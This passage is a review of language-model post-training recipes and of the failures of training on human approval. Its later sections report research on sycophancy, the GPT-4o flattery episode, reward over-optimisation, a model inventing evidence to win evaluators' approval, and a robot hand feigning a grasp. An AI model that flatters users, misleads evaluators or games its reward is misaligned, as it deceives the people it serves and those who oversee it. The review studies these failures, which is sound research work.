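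Nvidia concluded that a student model can outperform its teacher. But the student had a stronger base model than the teacher, so the result fits the view that post-training mainly brings out abilities learned in pretraining.

Nvidia built preference pairs by using programs to check answers where it could, for instance in mathematics. For other prompts, it first used a language model as the judge and later switched to its reward model. On the hardest chat comparisons in the RewardBench benchmark, the reward model picked the better answer 87 per cent of the time and the language model 54 per cent, little better than guessing.

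Nvidia also changed the preference loss. DPO uses only the order of two answers, so it pushes down a rejected answer that is nearly as good as the preferred one just as it would a terrible one. *Reward-aware preference optimisation* (RPO) gives each pair its own target:

$$\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l) \approx r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\Delta$ is the change in an answer's log probability, as in DPO. If the reward model scores the answers 2.0 and 1.8, training aims for a gap of 0.2 in implicit reward and no more.

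On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, Nemotron scored 61.4 after SFT, 61.7 after DPO and 78.2 after one round of RPO. Two more rounds raised the score to 79.9. The new loss may not explain all of the improvement, because Nvidia also used nearly twice as many preference pairs for RPO and filtered them less strictly.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Tülu 3 gives the clearest evidence of what each stage contributes, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate models. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and chose skills to improve, including mathematics, coding, precise instruction following and safety.

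#### Prompts and SFT

Many prompts came from public collections, such as OpenAssistant, FLAN and WildChat (real conversations between users and chatbots). To fill the gaps, the team had language models write new problems from the viewpoint of different people, using about 250,000 short descriptions such as "a machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". Without these descriptions, a model tends to repeat the same few problems. The team left out ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's training data, because users had never agreed to its use for training.

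It also searched the training prompts for text that overlapped with the tests, and removed 11 per cent of one collection of mathematics problems as a result.

For SFT, the team kept existing answers if people or leading models had written them, and had GPT-4o write most of the others. It then removed one kind of data at a time and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. Each kind mainly affected the skills it was meant for. Without the problems written from different viewpoints, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Without the mathematics data, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Removing the safety data left most other skills about the same.

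Small differences in score between large models may be due to chance. When the team trained the 70-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed, its average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. At 8 billion parameters, where the team ran these data experiments, the range was only 0.3 points.

#### DPO

The team built its DPO preference pairs the way Zephyr's were built, from four models' answers to each prompt, but used GPT-4o as the judge. Including answers from Tülu 3's own SFT model in some pairs improved the results, as earlier studies of on-policy data would suggest. Adding new prompts also helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not.

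The team used a version of DPO that divides the change in an answer's log probability by the answer's length. In ordinary DPO, small changes in the log probabilities of many tokens can add up to a large implicit reward for a long answer, so dividing by length reduces the incentive to write long answers. In an early test on the same data, this version raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3, while ordinary DPO and PPO both lowered it slightly. With other settings, though, it scored as low as 46.8, so the settings affected the score more than the choice of method did.

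In a later comparison, PPO performed almost as well as DPO, although the team had not tuned PPO much. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

#### RLVR

Tülu 3 coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for this last stage. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For an instruction such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs", the program counts the paragraphs. A correct answer gets a reward of 10 and a wrong one gets 0. PPO then trains the policy on this reward minus the usual KL penalty.

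The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. Adding the reward model's score to the program's score made the results noisier and usually worse, but the reward model was still useful for initialising the value function. Even with a program scoring the answers, the team saw over-optimisation. When the team weakened the KL penalty and the model drifted further, its average score across all benchmarks usually dropped.

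#### What each stage added

| Benchmark | 8B after SFT | 8B after DPO | 8B after RLVR | 70B after SFT | 70B after DPO | 70B after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
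| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

DPO raised the average score by about four points in both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval 2 alone accounts for 43 per cent of that gain in the smaller model and 54 per cent in the larger one. Chat quality probably improved less than this benchmark suggests, because one OpenAI model judges the answers and another chose the preferred answers used in training. DPO also raised mathematics scores by about ten points in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. A program can check those answers, so this gain is stronger evidence that preference training can improve more than style.

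Safety scores fell after SFT, mostly on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the smaller model's score dropped from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR.

RLVR barely changed the average score, but it improved the smaller model on all three skills it targeted. The 405-billion-parameter model gained more. DPO had lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and only 75 training steps of RLVR on mathematics problems alone raised it to 67.3. The score was still rising when the team ran out of computing time.

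All these figures come from benchmarks that the team used while developing the recipe, and RLVR used the training problems from GSM8K and MATH. So the team kept another set of benchmarks aside until the end. On these, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 29.9 after SFT, 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR. Each stage again raised the average, but some of the earlier gains did not carry over to the new benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter model had gained more than nine points on MATH, but on a new set of mathematics problems it scored 49.7 after SFT and 49.8 at the end. Lambert and colleagues think this is partly because the models tended to use the typesetting notation that MATH requires, which hurt their performance on the new problems.

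Instruction following also carried over poorly to new tests. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, and the Tülu 3 team wrote 52 new ones, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. The smaller Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on the new constraints, while Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 80.6 and 26.1. Both models seem to have learned the familiar constraints rather than how to follow precise instructions in general.

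### With and without online reinforcement learning

The recipes in the table all use SFT on largely model-written data, but they differ in whether online reinforcement learning follows. Meta and Nvidia did not use it, while Google, Apple, Alibaba and DeepSeek did. Tülu 3 used it only for answers that a program could check.

Gemma 2's models were small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so Google could use a reward model about ten times the size of the policy. Google also used a larger model as a teacher in two ways. The teacher generated most of the SFT answers, and it provided training targets for answers that the smaller model, the student, generated itself. At each token of those answers, training moved the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learned from on-policy data without needing a reward.

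Alibaba first trained Qwen2.5 offline, on carefully validated data, in skills that a reward model can't score reliably, such as reasoning and following instructions. It then trained the model online, using a reward model to score qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. Qwen2, the previous model, also had an offline and an online stage, but both used DPO, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). In the online stage, Alibaba used a reward model to build preference pairs from the current model's own answers. Alibaba called this RLHF, although neither stage used a reinforcement learning algorithm. It also merged models during Qwen2's training to limit the alignment tax.

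DeepSeek-V3 learned much of its reasoning from another model before reinforcement learning began. According to the review *DeepSeek* (2025), internal versions of DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, produced the SFT data for reasoning, and the older DeepSeek-V2.5 produced the rest. DeepSeek wanted V3 to check and reconsider its work as R1 did, without giving R1's very long answers.

These recipes don't show whether online reinforcement learning is worth the extra computing and complexity, because each company used different base models and data. Meta did compare PPO with DPO for Llama 3, and found that DPO needed less computing and performed better, especially on IFEval. A member of Meta's team quoted in Lambert's Interconnects article said that a simple loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO was also practical, because it let many groups work on separate skills and feed their data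 into the same process. Lambert thinks that online reinforcement learning can ultimately produce better results, and that companies chose DPO largely because it is simpler.

### Lambert's account of a new standard

In mid-2024 Lambert argued in Interconnects that these reports had revealed a new standard recipe. The old rule of thumb was 10,000 good instructions and 100,000 preference comparisons, nearly all from people. He thought the new recipe depended on four assumptions:

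- Model-written data can be better than human data, especially for difficult demonstrations.
- RLHF can scale much further than instruction tuning.
- The best results take several rounds of training and generation.
- Filtering the data is the most important part of training.

Lambert based this on Llama 3, Nemotron, Apple's models and, to some extent, Gemma 2. Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 came later, so they are a fairer test of it.

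The claim about model-written data is the best supported. Every recipe in the table used a lot of it, and Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-V3 relied on it as heavily as the earlier models had. In Meta's work on code, however, the largest model benefited from its own answers only after an outside check had corrected or removed the bad ones.

The claim about RLHF is harder to support. Lambert quotes Thomas Scialom, who led alignment for Llama 3, saying he would spend his entire alignment data budget on preferences. But the SFT datasets also grew much larger. Nvidia used a million SFT examples and at most 300,000 preference pairs, and Tülu 3 had a similar ratio. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Alibaba went from about 500,000 SFT examples to millions. Scialom's view makes more sense as a claim about people's time. Models had largely taken over writing the answers, while Meta still paid for human judgements. Lambert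 estimates, partly from rumours, that Meta spent at least $10 million to $20 million on them.

Several rounds of training were common among the companies Lambert studied, but the reports on Tülu 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemma 2 each describe a single pass. Lambert's Tülu 3 team tried rejection sampling but found that it gained too little to justify the computing it took. The team found that public models often failed to pick the best answer. Meta's reward model, trained on many human comparisons, could presumably do better. Lambert had also suggested that one reason for the rounds was that annotation companies deliver comparisons in batches.

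Nearly all the developers described extensive filtering, and Apple called data quality "the key to model success". Apple chose its SFT mixture by raising or lowering the share of each kind of data, retraining, and seeing how benchmark scores changed. It also found that the best SFT model did not always lead to the best model after RLHF. But nobody tested whether filtering matters more than everything else, and Meta's overly strict code filter shows that more filtering isn't always better.

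### What the closed laboratories did not disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published no comparable account of the main models they sold in 2024, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. They did not disclose how many demonstrations and comparisons they used, how much of this data came from models, how many rounds of training they ran, or what each stage contributed. Lambert and Timbers say that closed recipes that year used many stages of RLHF, but cite no source. In his 2024 article, Lambert had to rely on rumours about OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of model-written data.

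Outside estimates of how much computing went to post-training are rough. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Lambert's slides for a November 2026 talk, estimated that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024, and pretraining 67 per cent.

Companies that released their models still withheld details of their post-training. Meta did not publish the preference comparisons used to train Llama 3, and Google did not say who had labelled Gemma 2's. Lambert and colleagues reported that, as of 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data. Without that data, outsiders can't check whether a model was trained on its test questions. Tülu 3's data is public, so its scores are easier to interpret than those of the commercial models it competed with.

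## Failures of training on human approval, 2022 to 2025

Most of the 2024 recipes used a reward model at some stage, and training pushes a language model toward whatever raises the reward model's score. The failures in this section come from that score, rather than from other side effects of preference training such as the alignment tax, poorer calibration and loss of variety. A reward model can give the wrong scores to answers unlike those it was trained on, or it can learn people's preferences accurately, including their mistakes.

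### Over-optimisation of a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can raise a reward model's score before its real quality falls. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they measured real quality with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, which is rejection sampling without the fine-tuning, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

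The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold scores fitted these formulas:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. The slope of the first formula is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It returns to its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times as large as at the peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

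If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, drops to 1.12 when it is 20, and returns to zero when it is about 55. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady progress throughout.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

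They explain the curve by two kinds of error. The first is noise. If a proxy's score is true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally, only half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. Noise of this simple kind slows improvement but can't reverse it. The second kind causes the fall, and it arises when the policy produces answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy would learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after extra words stopped helping.

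Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but did not over-optimise more.

#### What KL penalties and fresh comparisons can do

The usual defence is the KL penalty. In these experiments, it raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings, but if it holds, a penalty can keep a policy near the peak gold score without raising that peak.

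Fresh comparisons look more promising. If developers divide the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula gives an extra gold score of $\beta d\log k$. In the example, a policy that reaches a KL divergence of 55 in one round ends with no gain, but covering the same distance in four rounds would give it a gain of about 5. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Still, it fits the practice of Anthropic and Meta, which both collected new comparisons about once a week.

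Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their new formula also includes the amount of preference data and accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

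All this research treats the gold model's choices as correct by definition, so it measures how badly a proxy can copy those choices but doesn't account for the possibility that they are wrong.

### Answer length

RLHF usually makes answers longer, as Stiennon and colleagues had already seen with summaries. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of PPO's apparent benefit came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three sets of preferences. The WebGPT set contains annotators' choices between answers to general questions. The Stack set uses votes on technical answers. The RLCD set contains pairs of answers to the same prompt, both written by a language model under instructions designed to make one better than the other.

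To separate the effect of length from other effects on reward, they sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after PPO within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. They used language models as judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, SFT model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
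| Average answer length after PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Judges preferred PPO to SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Judges preferred length-only PPO to SFT | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did as well as the learned reward model. The judges' preference for long answers may explain some of this, but not all. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged just 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens, but judges preferred those only 48 per cent of the time. Length-only training also worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the policy from lengthening its answers through repetition, so it added description instead.

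PPO made answers longer than those of the SFT models, but the bias towards length began earlier in the pipeline. Annotators slightly preferred longer WebGPT answers, choosing them 55.7 per cent of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Most comparisons were hard for the reward model to learn from, and in the few it learned confidently, the longer answer tended to be the one annotators had chosen.

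Tripling the KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but judges preferred those from standard PPO. Balancing the comparisons, so that long and short answers won equally often, gave the best result on Stack. Answers became shorter than the SFT model's, and in 57 per cent of cases judges preferred them to those from standard PPO. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced comparisons was right only 52.6 per cent of the time. Better data can help, provided the comparisons contain something other than length for a reward model to learn.

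### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they repeated the mistake, although they could identify the real author. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, they often gave way. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. In one case an assistant correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India.

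#### What the comparisons reward

To see whether human feedback encourages this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using only these features predicted the crowdworkers' choices 71.3 per cent of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, so the comparisons reward both qualities, which conflict when the user is wrong.

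Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether a reward model and human raters would favour persuasive endorsements of false beliefs over corrections. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts. Even so, the result suggests that collecting more comparisons from the same kind of annotator would not fully solve the problem.

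#### Whether RLHF is the cause

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and during training it gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced some forms of sycophancy. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the bias in the preference comparisons.

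Research on sycophancy in base models seemed contradictory. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that in 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. A later rerun of one of those tests on OpenAI's base models found almost no sycophancy.

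Yao and colleagues argue that these studies measured different things. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base model to release, on multiple-choice questions. Their method separates how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. For example, a base model might favour the right option by 1 unit of log probability and its tuned version by 5. A user's wrong suggestion worth 2 units would change the base model's answer but not the tuned version's, although it influenced both equally. Post-training made all the models hold their answers more firmly, so counting only changed answers makes tuned models look less influenced by users than they are.

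They found two behaviours with different origins:

- **Deferring to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.** Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Post-training often increased the weight of the user's opinion but rarely changed the order of the sources.
- **Giving way to an objection comes mostly from post-training.** When the user objected without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base model did.

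SFT was enough to make models give way to disagreement. In Tülu 3, the SFT model gave way most often and DPO reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the problem grew at every stage. The main experiments used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters and recorded single-letter answers, so they may not describe larger assistants that reason before replying. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also found that base models were generally better at holding a position than their instruction-tuned versions. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini resisted disagreement best, so post-training does not always make models give way.

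Sycophancy affects personal advice as well as answers to factual questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) say in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers have not checked whether people perceive the models' answers as sycophantic.

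### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users noticed an extreme case after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then in use in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined several rewards, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its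 main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but that trial partly relied on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had used as a reward, so it was unlikely to reveal the reward's flaws. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

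The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics were good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

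The episode is strong evidence that rewarding approval can go wrong in a widely used product, but weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. Users' ratings of single answers also differ from annotators' comparisons between answers, so this was not RLHF in the strict sense. If OpenAI's main reward really had been restraining sycophancy, then reinforcement learning can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

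### Answers that convince evaluators

An annotator who can't tell whether an answer is right may reward it for seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was correct. In the second, students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program and could write their own tests.

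For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval after reinforcement learning | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
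|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved, so the extra approval mostly didn't reflect more accurate answers. Evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that students wrote. Both models in each comparison had the same SFT, which suggests the reward caused the difference. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less.

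These results are in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward exploitation. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on the forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic. The critics did not repeat every experiment, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Until someone reproduces the effect with corrected code, the figures in the table are poor evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF produces it.

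### Which problems RLHF can fix

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted such criticisms into two groups. They call a problem tractable if developers could address it by improving RLHF, and fundamental if fully solving it would require something other than RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not strict.

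Developers can reduce careless mistakes by paying annotators better or giving them more time, and they can screen for biased or malicious annotators. They can also address errors that arise because annotators see too little. In one experiment, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. Better views would help prevent this.

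Casper and colleagues classify two limits of human judgement as fundamental. The first is that people cannot evaluate difficult work well, even with plenty of time. In one study the paper cites, evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The second is that people can be misled, and RLHF rewards a model whenever it misleads them. They also classify the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, because budgets are limited.

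#### Ensembles, AI feedback and written principles

One proposed remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. If three models score an answer at 2.0, 1.9 and −0.5, the policy receives −0.5, so it gains little by exploiting a flaw that only one or two of them have. But reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share a bias, such as scoring longer answers higher, and taking the lowest score can't correct an error that all of them make.

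Replacing some human feedback with AI feedback can help where a model judges more carefully than a hurried annotator, but it doesn't guarantee truthfulness. Claude 2's reward model was trained on AI judgements of harmlessness and human judgements of helpfulness, and it still sometimes preferred sycophantic answers. Sharma and colleagues improved it without retraining by starting each conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The modified version chose truthful answers somewhat more often but still fell well short of a perfect judge.

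Written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution, make the goal explicit, but developers also have to enforce them. OpenAI's principles for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI still released the April update, because the rewards favoured agreement and no launch test checked for sycophancy.

#### Disagreement among people

Careful people can want different things, so better judgement would not settle every disagreement. InstructGPT's annotators often disagreed. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a formal answer and 40 per cent a friendly one. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores the formal answer only log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. But with a KL penalty coefficient (β) as small as InstructGPT's, even that difference pushes the policy strongly towards giving everyone the majority's answer.

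Casper and colleagues consider choosing more representative annotators a tractable problem, but doing so would make the 60 per cent figure more accurate without changing this outcome. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and said it would let them choose among several personalities. That could accommodate differences in tone but would not help when users disagree about a fact, because giving each of them the answer they prefer would again be sycophancy.

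## What has become of the recipe since late 2024

Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used checkable answers for one late part of their training, whereas two reasoning models made such answers central to theirs. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the algorithm or the data. It did publish a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, which Lambert reproduces in his November 2026 slides. Accuracy rose as OpenAI used more computing in training and as the model used more on each problem.

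The second model, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025 with a description of how DeepSeek had trained it.

### R1-Zero, a model without SFT

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by running reinforcement learning directly on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without any demonstrations. The researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. Their prompt only told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

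In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A program rewarded answers that were correct and that kept to the format. DeepSeek used no reward model here, because it had found that large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit one. GRPO then turned the rewards $r_i$ for one question into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

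Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0 (leaving the format reward aside). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every answer has an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking a majority vote over several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent. The answers also got much longer, although the reward did not favour length, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives.

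R1-Zero is strong evidence that reasoning can improve enormously without SFT, but the method probably needs a base model that already gives usable answers fairly often. In Chu and colleagues' card game, reinforcement learning without SFT failed because the model rambled.

### Why R1 brought SFT and preference rewards back

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its rewards did not cover. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages.

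| Stage | Data | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SFT | Thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style | Imitation |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Reasoning questions | Checkable rewards, plus one for keeping to a single language |
| 3. SFT | Answers selected by rejection sampling, plus data for writing and other general tasks | Imitation |
| 4. Reinforcement learning | Reasoning questions and general requests | Checkable rewards, plus reward models for helpfulness and safety |

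The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, and DeepSeek accepted this small alignment tax because people could then follow the reasoning.

The last stage looks like RLHF, but a language model judged helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The researchers also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset, which addresses the length bias that Singhal and colleagues had found. For safety, they trained a second reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

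Even so, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking, its term for over-optimisation. Unlike a program that compares answers with known results, a reward model trained to assess helpfulness apparently couldn't be used for thousands of steps, which helps explain why RLVR became the main stage and preference training a short one.

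### The growing share of computing

SemiAnalysis, whose chart Lambert reproduces, estimates that post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining fell to 7 per cent. These are an outside firm's figures, and those for the later quarters are rougher still, but the shift would be large even if the estimates were well off.

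Much of the extra computing probably goes into long tasks. The slides also include measurements of a million attempts from one day of Microsoft's reinforcement learning. The median attempt at an instruction-following prompt took 2 minutes and a single turn. In software engineering, it took 93 minutes and 249 turns, as the model read files, ran commands and reacted to the results. Using language models to grade answers requires more computing still.

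### Olmo 3 keeps all three methods

Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, is the clearest open example of a model family trained with both the older stages and RLVR. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the 7-billion-parameter versions were trained. The reasoning model, Think, went through SFT, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts with checkable rewards and no KL penalty. The ordinary assistant, Instruct, started from Think's SFT model and went through more SFT on 2.2 million examples without written-out reasoning, then its own DPO stage and the same reinforcement learning.

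The institute tested whether DPO was still useful. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more SFT on the preferred answers from the DPO data lowered the Think model's scores on every test, while DPO on the full pairs raised them. The preferred answers were evidently not good enough to imitate, so the improvement must have come from the contrast with the rejected ones.

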